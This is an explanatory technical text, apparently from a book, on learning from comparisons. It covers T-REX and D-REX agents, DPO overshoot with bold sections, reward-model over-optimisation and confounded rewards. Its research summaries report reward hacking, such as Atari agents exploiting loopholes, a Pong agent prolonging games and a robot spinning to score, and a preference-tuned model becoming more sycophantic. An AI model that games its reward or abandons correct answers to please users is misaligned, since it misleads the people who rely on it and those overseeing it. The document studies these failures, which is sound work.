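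Comparisons can teach a concept that peaks at a middle value. If a teacher says that dose 3 is better than both dose 1 and dose 5, a flexible learner can fit that peak. A designer who still wants a guarantee of monotonicity can split the concept into two scores, one for the drug's effect on the disease and one for its side effects. Each score may plausibly rise with the dose, while the difference between them can still rise and then fall.

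A designer can find a mistaken constraint by training the model with and without it and checking where the two versions disagree. This works only where there are data. If the trial had stopped at dose 3, the benefits would have been 2, 6 and 8, and both versions could fit them perfectly. The constrained model would then guarantee that dose 5 is at least as good as dose 3.

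## Does the learned score hold beyond the range of the examples?

A learned score that extrapolates well ranks new cases correctly, and it may also measure correctly how much they differ. If the ranking holds, a pass at 2 cm scores higher for closeness than clip E at 5 cm, even though the learner never saw anything closer than E. If the amounts hold too, equal differences in score still represent equal differences in the property. A correct ranking is enough to pick the best of several candidates, but averaging scores also requires correct amounts.

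### Straight lines beyond the data

A weighted sum, like the 2011 formula for photographs, can only continue in the direction it learned. The smile score, with weights of 0.6 for the mouth and −0.2 for brightness, rises by 0.6 with each extra unit of mouth curve, however broad the smile. The unwanted brightness weight also continues to affect the score outside the training range. Brightness in the training photos ran only from 1 to 3, so this weight could shift a score by at most 0.4. But a photo with a mouth value of 6 and a brightness of 12 scores 1.2, while photo R scores 2 with a mouth value of only 4.

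Many neural networks that learn a curve stop curving soon after the data end. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained ReLU networks on simple functions and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range. Along directions leading away from the origin (the point where every input is zero), the lines fitted almost perfectly (R² above 0.99). They also proved that this happens for extremely wide two-layer networks trained with squared error. The proof doesn't cover networks trained on pairs, but any ReLU network has finitely many bends, so its output must eventually become straight whatever the loss, though perhaps not as soon.

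Whether a straight line keeps the order depends on the true shape. Suppose a network learns a property from inputs between 0 and 4, then continues at the slope it had reached at 4:

| True property | True value at 4 | True value at 10 | Network's value at 10 | Order of 4 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 16 | 100 | 64 | right |
| √x | 2 | 3.2 | 3.5 | right |
| 12x − x² | 32 | 20 | 56 | wrong |

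Xu and colleagues report that ReLU networks fail to extrapolate squares, square roots and cosine waves. They measured percentage error, which tests whether the predicted amounts are accurate. As the table shows, a network with one input can fail that test on squares and square roots and still put every example in the right order. The order goes wrong when the property switches between rising and falling somewhere beyond the data.

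With several inputs, the examples also have to vary in enough directions. Xu and colleagues proved that their very wide networks learn a linear property everywhere if there are enough training examples and they extend from the origin in all directions. When the researchers restricted some inputs to positive values, or held one fixed, errors outside the data were much larger. They connect this with misleading correlations. For example, if camels appear only in deserts in a photo collection, the photos don't determine how the network should treat a camel on grass. A weighted sum needs less varied data, because the examples only have to determine one weight per input.

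### Doing better than every demonstration

Extrapolation matters most when an agent treats the score as a goal, since it will look for states that score higher than anything in the examples. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) tried to use such extrapolation to improve on poor demonstrations. Earlier methods mostly copied a demonstrator or fitted a reward that made the demonstrator seem nearly optimal, so a poor demonstrator led to a poor agent. Their method, T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation), instead fits a reward that explains why some demonstrations rank above others.

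For each of eight Atari video games, the researchers recorded an agent playing 12 times at different early stages of its training and ranked the recordings by their true scores. Twelve recordings form only 66 pairs, so for most games they cut 6,000 pairs of short clips from the recordings, each clip 50 to 100 observations long. A network assigns a reward to every moment in a clip, and training with the Bradley–Terry model adjusts these rewards so that clips from better recordings get higher total rewards.

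Some of these labels are wrong, because even a good game has bad stretches. Brown and colleagues made sure that the clip from the better recording never started earlier in its game than the other clip, which encourages rewards that rise as the game progresses. They hid the on-screen score and the number of lives so that the network couldn't just read them. They then trained a new agent by reinforcement learning on the fitted reward for 50 million frames, with no further comparisons.

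To test the reward itself, they plotted its predicted total for each recording against the true score, including recordings much better than any demonstration. They rescaled the predictions to match the range of the true scores, so the plots can show whether better play earns a higher total, but not whether the reward has the right units.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX agent | Predicted totals beyond the demonstrations |
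|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | accurate |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | accurate |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | accurate |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | accurate |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | accurate |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | weaker correlation |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | weaker correlation |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | weaker correlation |

The agents beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. Each agent's score is the best of three training runs, averaged over 30 plays, so a typical run would do somewhat worse. In five of those seven games, the plots also show that the learned reward extrapolates well. In Space Invaders, the frame with the highest predicted reward shows every alien destroyed and the player's barriers intact, although no demonstration got that far.

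Pong counts as a success because the agent lost by 2 points on average, while the best demonstration lost by 6. But the learned reward was higher for long, close games, so the agent learned to prolong the game rather than to win it.

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid while a snake called Coily gives chase. The agent learned to score repeatedly by getting Coily to jump off the edge, which never happens in the demonstrations. It scored forty times as much as the best demonstration, even though its learned reward poorly predicted the true scores of other recordings. When crowd workers supplied the rankings and got about a quarter of the pairs wrong, the agent scored even more, 66,082. A high game score is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward is accurate. This trick happened to earn real points, but such an inaccurate reward could just as well have led the agent to a trick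 that earned none.

The simulated robots show more clearly what the reward extrapolates. One of them, HalfCheetah, is meant to run forward as fast as possible. In its worst set of demonstrations it only crawls, and the best of these covered a distance of 12.5. The T-REX agent reached 46.9 by crawling faster, while an agent trained on the true reward reached 199. The learned reward had captured how the demonstrations improved, and the agent continued that improvement without discovering how to run. With better demonstrations of up to 89.9, T-REX reached 143. For a four-legged robot called Ant, the predicted totals correlated less well with the true ones, and an agent given demonstrations of up to 54.6 reached only 7.3.

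Brown and colleagues also used recordings of human beginners, again ranked by true score. The agent beat the best human score in three games, including Video Pinball, where it scored 20,000 against 4,210. But it scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best human scored 2,600, and it scored less than half the human best in Ms Pacman. Both games, like Hero, require the player to find a way through a maze and balance several aims. Going "further in the same direction" may not mean much in such games, because what counts as progress keeps changing.

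### Automatic rankings

Later work on T-REX has mostly dealt with what it requires and where it fails. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for anyone to rank the recordings. Their method, D-REX, trains an agent to copy the demonstrations, then replaces a growing share of its actions with random ones. It ranks runs with fewer random actions higher, assuming that more randomness means worse play. The rest works as in T-REX. For Atari, they used five noise levels, from 2% to 100% random actions, and recorded 20 runs at each.

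D-REX agents beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. The exception was Pong, where they lost by 9.5 points on average, although the best demonstration won by 14. In Q*bert, they scored 22,544 through a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points. To test whether the learned reward had only taught agents to stay alive, Brown and colleagues trained other agents with a constant reward of 1 per step. The D-REX agents did better than these in every game except Pong.

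In the same kind of plot as for T-REX, predictions tracked true scores fairly well in most tasks. The extra recordings in these plots came from agents that had trained for longer on the true reward. This is an easier test than training an agent on the learned reward, because that agent will seek out situations where the learned reward is highest, including those where it is high by mistake. Recordings of ordinary good play may never include those situations.

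Brown and colleagues also proved a condition under which an agent is certain to beat its demonstrator, for rewards that are weighted sums of features:

demonstrator's shortfall > behaviour gap + 2 × (largest reward error) / (1 − γ)

The shortfall is how far the demonstrator's expected total falls below the best possible one, so a worse demonstrator has a larger shortfall and is easier to beat. The behaviour gap measures how differently the trained agent and an ideal agent behave. The discount factor γ sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. With γ = 0.99, an agent that earns 1 point per step has a discounted total of 100. If the learned reward is off by at most 0.01 in every state, the last term is 2, so the demonstrator has to fall short by more than 2 points plus the behaviour gap.

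The theorem's condition covers "any state", so the error has to be small even in states that no demonstration visits. The theorem therefore assumes that the reward extrapolates accurately, and it gives no reason to expect such accuracy from a ranking of poor demonstrations.

### Following the agent, or holding it back

Both methods finish fitting the reward before the agent starts to learn from it. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that the agent can then reach states that are not in the demonstrations. It also questions D-REX's assumption that more noise always means worse performance, which may not hold in more complex tasks.

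One remedy is to keep collecting comparisons as the agent improves. Brown and colleagues compare T-REX with an earlier method that did this. The earlier method used 3,400 comparisons during training, while T-REX needs at most 66 before training. The earlier method scored 35,000 in Hero and won at Pong by 19 points, but T-REX did better in Q*bert and Seaquest. The earlier method started from much better demonstrations, so the extra comparisons may not fully explain its results.

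The method in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* generates more comparisons without asking people for them. It refits the reward as the agent trains, ranking good demonstrations above anything the agent does and failed ones below it, so new behaviour enters the ranking as soon as it appears. But ranking good demonstrations above the agent's behaviour becomes wrong once the agent outperforms its teacher, which is what T-REX was designed to achieve.

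Another remedy is to keep the agent close to the data. In *TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025), the agent never interacts with its environment during training. The researchers use T-REX to fit a reward to some ranked recordings, label a whole stored dataset with it, and train an agent on that dataset with a penalty for departing from the recorded actions. Over 12 datasets of simulated robots, the agents' scores total 1,017, compared with 992 for agents trained on the true reward. The 1,017 counts the best result for each dataset from four versions, which ranked 5%, 10%, 50% or all of the recordings. Each version alone totals between 960 and 987, which is still close to 992.

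That is a good result for a reward learned only from rankings, though these came from the true reward and not from people. It is weak evidence about extrapolation, because the penalty keeps the agent near behaviour already in the dataset, so it rarely needs a score for anything unfamiliar.

Several recent robot systems get their comparisons from the order of frames in a video. If a clip shows a robot completing a task, later frames count as closer to success than earlier ones, so nobody has to compare them by hand. Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rewarding DINO* that such a reward is defined only for states like those in the videos. A robot that learns from scratch spends its early training in other states, making mistakes that no successful demonstration includes. Some systems play videos backwards to add examples of lost progress.

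Krack and colleagues widened the range of examples instead. They recorded expert and random behaviour in 24 simulated tasks, and trained a network on pairs of camera images ordered by the simulator's reward. The network ordered more than 80% of new pairs correctly when the true rewards differed by between 6% and 70% of the full range. Accuracy fell for larger differences, although these should be easier to judge. This happened because two moments can look almost the same but have very different rewards, for instance just before and just after an object slips from the gripper. Their approach also requires someone to write down the true reward for each training task, and people often use comparisons because they can't do that.

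### Order against amounts

None of this shows whether models extrapolate better from comparisons than from measured amounts. Protein design allows a direct test, because laboratories measure how well each protein works. Researchers can train one model to predict the measurements (regression) and an identical one using only their order.

Brookes, Otwinowski and Sinai (2023), in *Contrastive losses as generalized models of global epistasis*, did this with a squared-error loss and a Bradley–Terry loss. The table shows how well each model ordered unseen variants of two proteins: GB1, which binds to another molecule, and AAV, the shell of a virus. A score of 1 is a perfect rank correlation, and 0 is no better than chance.

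| Training and test data | GB1, regression | GB1, pairs | AAV, regression | AAV, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Train on poor variants, test on good ones | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Train on single mutations, test on combinations | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Training on pairs usually gives better results than regression, but the gain is much smaller than the drop from testing outside the range of the training examples. Part of the drop from poor variants to good ones is expected, because proteins that all work well are harder to rank. Regression scored higher in only one case, GB1 with single mutations, where results varied so much between runs that the difference means little. Designers mainly want to find the best variants, and the evidence that pairs help with this is mixed. Among models trained on poor variants, those trained on pairs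 found 44% of the top tenth for GB1, against 38% with regression. For AAV, regression did slightly better, with 18% against 17%.

Brookes and colleagues explain the advantage of pairs by how the measurement relates to the mutations. In many proteins, mutations contribute to a hidden quality in a fairly simple way, and the measurement is a curved but always increasing function of that quality. Suppose the original protein has a quality of 0, each of two mutations adds 1, and the measurement is e raised to the quality. The measurement is then 1 for the original protein, 2.7 with either mutation alone, and 7.4 with both. One mutation adds 1.7, so two would add 3.4 if the effects summed, but they add 6.4. A regression model has to treat the difference as an interaction between the two mutations, and it needs extra data to learn many such interactions. The curve doesn't change the order of the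 proteins, so a model trained on pairs can learn how mutations contribute to the hidden quality without fitting the curve.

In simulations with measurements for 256 of 1,024 possible sequences, regression got worse as the curve distorted the data more, while models trained on pairs often ordered the sequences almost perfectly. Their scores matched the measured amounts poorly because comparisons constrain the order of scores but not the distances between them. This freedom also helps the models order sequences correctly when the data are distorted.

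Engineers face a similar problem when they have a fixed set of past designs and can't test new ones. They train a model to score designs and then search for the design with the highest score, which tends to take the search outside the range of the past designs. Tan, Xue and colleagues (2024) argue in *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* that the model only has to rank designs correctly, since the goal is to find the best design, not to predict its exact value.

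They tested this on good designs held out of the training data. They ran five existing methods eight times on each of five tasks and compared each model's accuracy on the held-out designs with the quality of the design it finally chose. Low squared error did not reliably predict a good final design, with rank correlations between −0.57 and 0.24. A measure of how well the model picked out the top designs was a better predictor on every task, but its correlation was about 0.5 on two tasks and weak or close to zero on the other three. The quality of the final design therefore depends on much more than how well the model ranks held-out designs.

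Tan and colleagues then trained models with ranking losses, and two of these placed best on average among 22 methods. The models were good at ordering designs outside the training range but poor at predicting their values. Both losses use the measured values as well as the ranking, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. The change of loss also doesn't account for the whole gain. When the researchers changed only the loss in plain gradient ascent, which improves a design in small steps, the score for an ant-like robot rose from 0.27 to 0.28. The best design in the data scored 0.57, and their full method reached 0.95. Much of the rest of the gain probably comes from how they built the training data, as 10,000 random lists of 1,000 designs each.

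A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), uses order alone. Most of its training pairs compare one of the best 20% of known designs with one of the rest, so that the model learns mainly what distinguishes the top designs. The researchers tested the method on a standard function with two inputs and three peaks, after removing the best 40% of the points. Regression flattened the landscape and missed one peak almost entirely, while their method recovered all three. On the five design tasks, its average place was 1.6, compared with 2.6 for the 2024 ranking method.

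Lyu and colleagues also measured how often each model ranked a nearly optimal design below a worse one, at increasing distances from the data. Their method made the fewest errors at every distance, but all the models made more as the distance grew. Their theory gives an upper limit on this error, and the limit rises with the distance between the best designs and the data. An upper limit doesn't prove that a model must fail far from the data, but the experiment suggests that models do. For high-risk uses, Lyu and colleagues suggest methods that can decline to judge a design instead of always pursuing the highest score.

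## What happens when a language model is trained to prefer "more"?

A language model trained to prefer "more" of something usually starts to produce more of it, sometimes far more than any example contained. T-REX agents went beyond their demonstrations by following a separate learned reward, while preference tuning uses the pairs to change the model's behaviour directly.

### A loss with no target

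DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before training, the reference model. The score of an answer y to a prompt x is

s(y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes that answer, π_ref(y | x) is the reference model's probability, and β sets the scale. If people chose y₁ over y₂, training minimises

loss = −log σ( s(y₁) − s(y₂) )

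where σ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with the language model itself supplying the scores.

Before training, both scores are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 1, and the chosen answer becomes twice as likely as before while the rejected one becomes half as likely. The gap is then log 4, or 1.39, and the loss falls to 0.22. The loss also falls to 0.22 if the chosen answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely. The loss depends only on the gap, and a wider gap always lowers it. How much of the property either answer has isn't part of the formula, so the missing zero point carries over to the model's behaviour. The formula doesn't distinguish a preference for 3 headings over 2 from a preference for 30 over 20.

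*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of methods that differ only in the function applied to the gap. One of them, IPO, uses (gap − 1)², which is lowest when the gap is exactly 1. This sets a target for the change in the answers' relative probabilities, not for the number of headings.

### Three bold sections against two

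Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* with a property that software can count. They asked a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for answers with bold sections, and it wrote an average of 5.9 sections per answer. They then collected answers with exact numbers of sections. They trained some copies of the model to imitate these answers and trained others on pairs of answers through DPO.

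| Training | Average number of bold sections afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 9 sections | 24.6 |
| Imitate answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| Imitate answers with 2 | 2.9 |
| Prefer 3 over 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 over 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one 3-section answer over another | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate 3-section answers lowered the count, but training it to prefer those answers to 2-section ones raised the count almost fourteenfold. The results for the reversed and equal pairs rule out a general effect of DPO as the cause of the increase. In the example Geng and colleagues print, the tuned model bolds nearly every word, so the bold text is useless as headings.

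Models trained by imitation also overshot. The one that imitated 9-section answers produced 24.6 sections on average, and all three imitating models produced more sections than the answers they were shown. Geng and colleagues don't explain this. Their table gives only averages, so a few answers with very many sections could account for it. The 81.1 may also be an extreme case. They defined quality as the number of bold sections and picked the training settings on a validation set, so the selection may have favoured the settings that overshot most.

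### Learning from weaker models

By that definition of quality, 81.1 is a success. Geng and colleagues wanted to know whether the same thing happens with real quality. Their delta learning hypothesis is that the difference, or delta, between the two answers in a pair can improve a model, even when the chosen answer is no better than what the model already writes and imitating it would do nothing or make the model worse.

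In one test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on 50,000 prompts to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The preferred answers were therefore no better than what the model could already produce. Its average score over eight benchmarks still rose slightly, from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own answers instead lowered the average to 62.7, and reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2. These controls are consistent with the gain coming from the comparison between stronger and weaker answers.

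The larger test used Tülu 3, an openly documented 8-billion-parameter model. Its developers had collected answers from many strong models and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to score them. Geng and colleagues started from the version of Tülu 3 that existed before preference tuning. They took every chosen answer from one small model and every rejected answer from a smaller one, without using a judge.

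| Source of the pairs | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Student's average after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No preference tuning | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own data | many models, mostly much stronger | 63.0 |

The best weak pairs matched the expensive data. The lead of 0.4 means little, because both teams reported the best of several random seeds. The averages include some ordinary teaching by a stronger model. On a test of competition mathematics, the 3B Qwen model scored 63.1 and the student scored 31.2, so the student's rise to 42.6 could have happened without any extrapolation. School mathematics gives clearer evidence of extrapolation, because the 3B Llama model scored 75.7, slightly below the student's 76.0, and its pairs still raised the student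 to 81.5.

### Why two poor teachers can help

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. Each model is a vector, and its output is yes when the input vector is less than 90° away from it. Inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, so a model's accuracy depends only on its angle to the true vector. Accuracy is 100% at 0°, 50% at 90° and 0% at 180°.

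In a two-dimensional example, the truth is (1, 0) and the student is (0.8, 0.6), which is 37° off and about 80% accurate. The better teacher is (0.6, 0.8), with 70% accuracy, and the worse one is (0, 1), which is no better than guessing. Moving the student towards either teacher turns it away from the truth. But training it to prefer the better teacher's labels over the worse one's moves it along the difference between them, (0.6, −0.2). Both teachers' second coordinates are too large, but the worse teacher's is larger, so subtracting it gives a negative value that reduces the student's own error.

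| Multiples of the difference added | Student | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.8, 0.6) | 80% |
| 1 | (1.4, 0.4) | 91% |
| 3 | (2.6, 0) | 100% |
| 10 | (6.8, −1.4) | 94% |
| No limit | approaches the direction of (0.6, −0.2) | 90% |

The student surpasses both teachers and then gets worse again, because the difference points only roughly towards the truth.

The order of the teachers isn't enough to guarantee an improvement. If the worse teacher is (0, −1), it is still 50% accurate, but the difference is now (0.6, 1.8). One step takes the student to (1.4, 2.4), and its accuracy falls to 67%. The theorem's main condition separates the two cases:

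κ = (c₁ − c₂)(1 − c₀²) − c₀ × overlap > 0

c₀, c₁ and c₂ are the cosines of the angles between the truth and the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. The overlap measures how far the difference between the teachers points along the student's existing error. It is 0.6 × (−0.2) = −0.12 in the first case, which gives κ = 0.31, and 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08 in the second, which gives κ = −0.65.

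With many dimensions, the errors of randomly drawn teachers are almost unrelated to the student's, so the overlap is usually close to zero. For an 80% student and teachers at 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs help if there are more than 2,000 dimensions. The proof also requires small training steps, large batches and an early stop. The factor 1 − c₀² shrinks as the student improves, so a better student gains less from the same pair of teachers.

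The assumption of random errors is the hardest to apply to language models, because models learn from much the same text and probably share many mistakes. The theorem explains how weak teachers can help, but a developer can't use it to tell whether a particular pair will help.

### When the gains stop

Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. The model being trained improved more as the average difference in rating between paired answers grew to about 0.55, then the gains levelled off. Improving the preferred answers also helped only until they were about as good as the trained model's own.

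The student got worse when it was trained to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers over those of either the 32- or the 14-billion one. During training, the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell, which the DPO loss allows. Geng and colleagues suspect that the student was unlearning good answers, because even the rejected ones were much better than its own. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes the training of a later open model, reports that using stronger models to write the answers brought no improvement at first, probably because the chosen and rejected answers were both too good to differ much. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), pairs from a 7B and a 3B search model lowered a stronger student's score on multi-step questions by 1.3 points.

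On reasoning tasks, a model may not learn what the pairs' labels suggest. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, trained a model on pairs of worked solutions to mathematics problems. They tried choosing a right solution over a wrong one, choosing a wrong one over a right one, and using pairs in which both were right or both were wrong. The model's score rose in every case, from about 71% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Choosing right over wrong worked best, but only by about a point. A larger gap between the two models that produced the solutions hardly helped with mathematics, but it did help with science and programming, which the pairs didn't cover.

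Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, got much worse results from single pairs of source models. For a 1-billion-parameter student, judged data from many models raised the average score by 4.8 points, while single pairs lowered it by 0.1 on average. They attribute the poor results to differences between the answers that are unrelated to quality. When one model writes every chosen answer, its habits predict which answer is labeled as chosen, and in one of their datasets the chosen answer was longer in 82% of pairs. Using nine source models, still without a judge, improved the results for three of four students, but not to the level of the judged data.

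This conflicts with the results of Geng and colleagues, who also matched the judged data for a 7-billion-parameter student from the same family. Curci and colleagues tried several pairs of source models but not the Qwen 2.5 pair that had worked best, so the choice of pair may explain much of the disagreement.

A student can also learn from a difference that nobody intended to teach. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, preference tuning raised the rate from 12% to 32%, although the data contain no clear examples of this behaviour. In half the pairs, the chosen answer came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The larger model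 gives in 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and training with the chosen and rejected answers swapped produced 0.6%. Training the model to imitate the chosen answers from the full dataset produced less than half the increase that DPO did. This is the same pattern as for the bold sections.

### From overshoot to over-optimisation

Developers who train with a separate reward model have long seen a similar problem, called over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, then selected answers with high proxy scores and checked their gold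 scores.

They used two methods. Best-of-n generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model, which measures how far the distribution of answers has drifted. The gain in gold score, R, followed

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

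The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. If a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or when choosing from about 1,400 answers. The gain returns to zero at d = 5. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold score.

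The number of bold sections overshot for a different reason. Gao's proxies gave some answers the wrong score, and a harder search found more of those answers. The bold-section pairs were in the right order, since an answer with 81 sections does have more than an answer with 3, but they didn't include a stopping point. More comparisons of the same kind would make a proxy more accurate, but they wouldn't teach a model to stop at five sections.

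Preference tuning can also make quality rise and then fall. Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 judge the results. When the settings allowed large drift, quality often peaked after only a quarter of the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest. IPO, which has a fixed target for the gap, drifted less than DPO, and the largest IPO model showed little or no over-optimisation.

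### Limiting the drift

How much drift a developer can afford depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a rule for the best achievable gain:

gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

With M comparisons, raising the limit K on KL divergence beyond roughly log M brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only about 40%.

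They tested how the gain depends on M over that range, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The square-root rule fitted closely (R² of 0.97 to 0.99 with error-free labels), though for the smallest proxies a gain proportional to log M fitted about equally well. They always measured the gain at its peak, which they found using the gold scores, so a developer without such scores would need another way to find it.

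Training statistics are a poor guide to whether training is still improving a model. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between how well a DPO model ordered the pairs and how good its summaries were. *EvalStop* (2026) compares rules for when to stop reinforcement learning from human feedback. Stopping when the training loss levelled off caught 38% of the over-optimising runs but also ended 25% of the healthy ones. Stopping based on outside evaluations ended only 1.5% of the healthy runs, and 98% of the runs it stopped were over-optimising. This method works only if the evaluations measure what the developer cares about.

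Many developers reduce the reward as the model drifts from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty gave no better gold score for the same amount of drift than training without it and stopping early, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings. Collecting new human feedback and retraining the reward model can slow over-optimisation, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that each round helps less than the one before.

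Another remedy limits how much reward an answer can earn. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) replaces the raw score r with σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of a reference answer, and averages this over several references. Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that a judge would prefer the new answer to the reference, so the reward levels off just below 1 as r rises. The model therefore gains little from extreme scores, although raising the score never reduces the reward.

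If a developer wants about five bold sections, the most direct remedy is probably to change the pairs, so that five sections are preferred to three in some pairs and to ten in others. Geng and colleagues didn't try such a mixture, but their reversed pairs show that DPO can lower the number as well as raise it.

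## Did the pairs teach the intended property?

In the bold-section experiment, software counted the sections, so it was clear what the pairs compared. But most pairs differ in many ways at once, and the learner can't tell from the answer "this one has more" which difference to use. A second property that rises and falls with the intended one across the training pairs is a *confound*. The comparisons then fit both properties, and the learner may pick up either one or a mixture.

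### When closer also means faster

Suppose the robot arm in the five clips moved faster the closer it came to the person:

| Clip | Nearest distance | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 cm | 10 cm/s |
| B | 60 cm | 50 cm/s |
| C | 40 cm | 70 cm/s |
| D | 20 cm | 90 cm/s |
| E | 5 cm | 105 cm/s |

The teacher compares all ten pairs for closeness and makes no mistakes. A score based only on speed agrees with every answer. The 2011 ranking method, given distance and speed as features, would use both. It favours small weights, so it would give the two features weights of equal size, and the score would be (speed − distance) / 30. Clip C, a pass at 40 cm, would then score 1, while a slow pass at 5 cm (10 cm/s) would score only 0.17, so the method would rank the near-collision as less close.

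More clips of the same kind wouldn't help. The teacher needs a pair that differs in speed but not in closeness, such as clip C and a new clip F, which also shows a pass at 40 cm but at 10 cm/s. The mixed score puts these two clips 2 points apart. If the teacher says they are about equally close, the weight on speed has to fall to zero, as the weight on brightness did for the smiling photos.

An ordered pair in which the two properties conflict is less decisive. Suppose the teacher says a pass at 20 cm and 50 cm/s is closer than clip C. This rules out a score based on speed alone, but the smallest weights that fit still give speed a seventh as much weight as distance.

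Either way, somebody has to suspect that speed is a confound before filming the extra clip. That is easy with two features, but there is no obvious limit to the possible confounds in photographs or text.

### High accuracy and bad behaviour

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied confounds in three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target with an arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they used the true reward to generate 52,326 comparisons, fitted a reward model to them, and trained a robot with that model.

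| Task | Held-out pairs ordered correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for these poorly performing robots than for the ones trained on the true reward. The robots had therefore learned to score well on the reward model, and the problem was in the reward model itself.

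The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. Its reward model's inputs included the angles and speeds of the joints, which don't affect the true reward, but higher speeds were slightly correlated with higher reward in the training data. The robot spun much faster than it moved in any of the comparisons, so even a small mistaken weight on speed produced a large predicted reward. Performance improved drastically when Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs, and it got worse as they left more of them in.

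Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help with feeding, because the problem came from a relevant input. In most recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour movement towards the back of the head, which fits those recordings about as well as favouring a short distance to the mouth. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

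Accuracy on held-out pairs does little to reveal such failures, because those pairs come from the same kind of recordings and contain the same correlations. In one set of experiments, reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5%.

Reward models also did worse when they lacked a relevant input. When the reward model's inputs included the food on the spoon, the feeding robot succeeded in 97% of trials. When they didn't, the robot still brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded in 4%. For scratching, more data and a larger network didn't solve the problem, but a ready-made input that recorded whether a scratch had happened improved performance drastically. This favours teaching such concepts separately first, as Bobu and colleagues did with feature traces, although correlated inputs can cause errors with feature traces too.

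Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, deliberately confounded size with colour. A simulated robot was supposed to handle the larger of two cubes, and in the training pairs for each task the larger cube always had the same colour. At test time, they swapped the colours. For picking up the cube, a Bradley–Terry reward model ordered 98% of pairs correctly before the swap and 54% after it, where guessing would give 50%.

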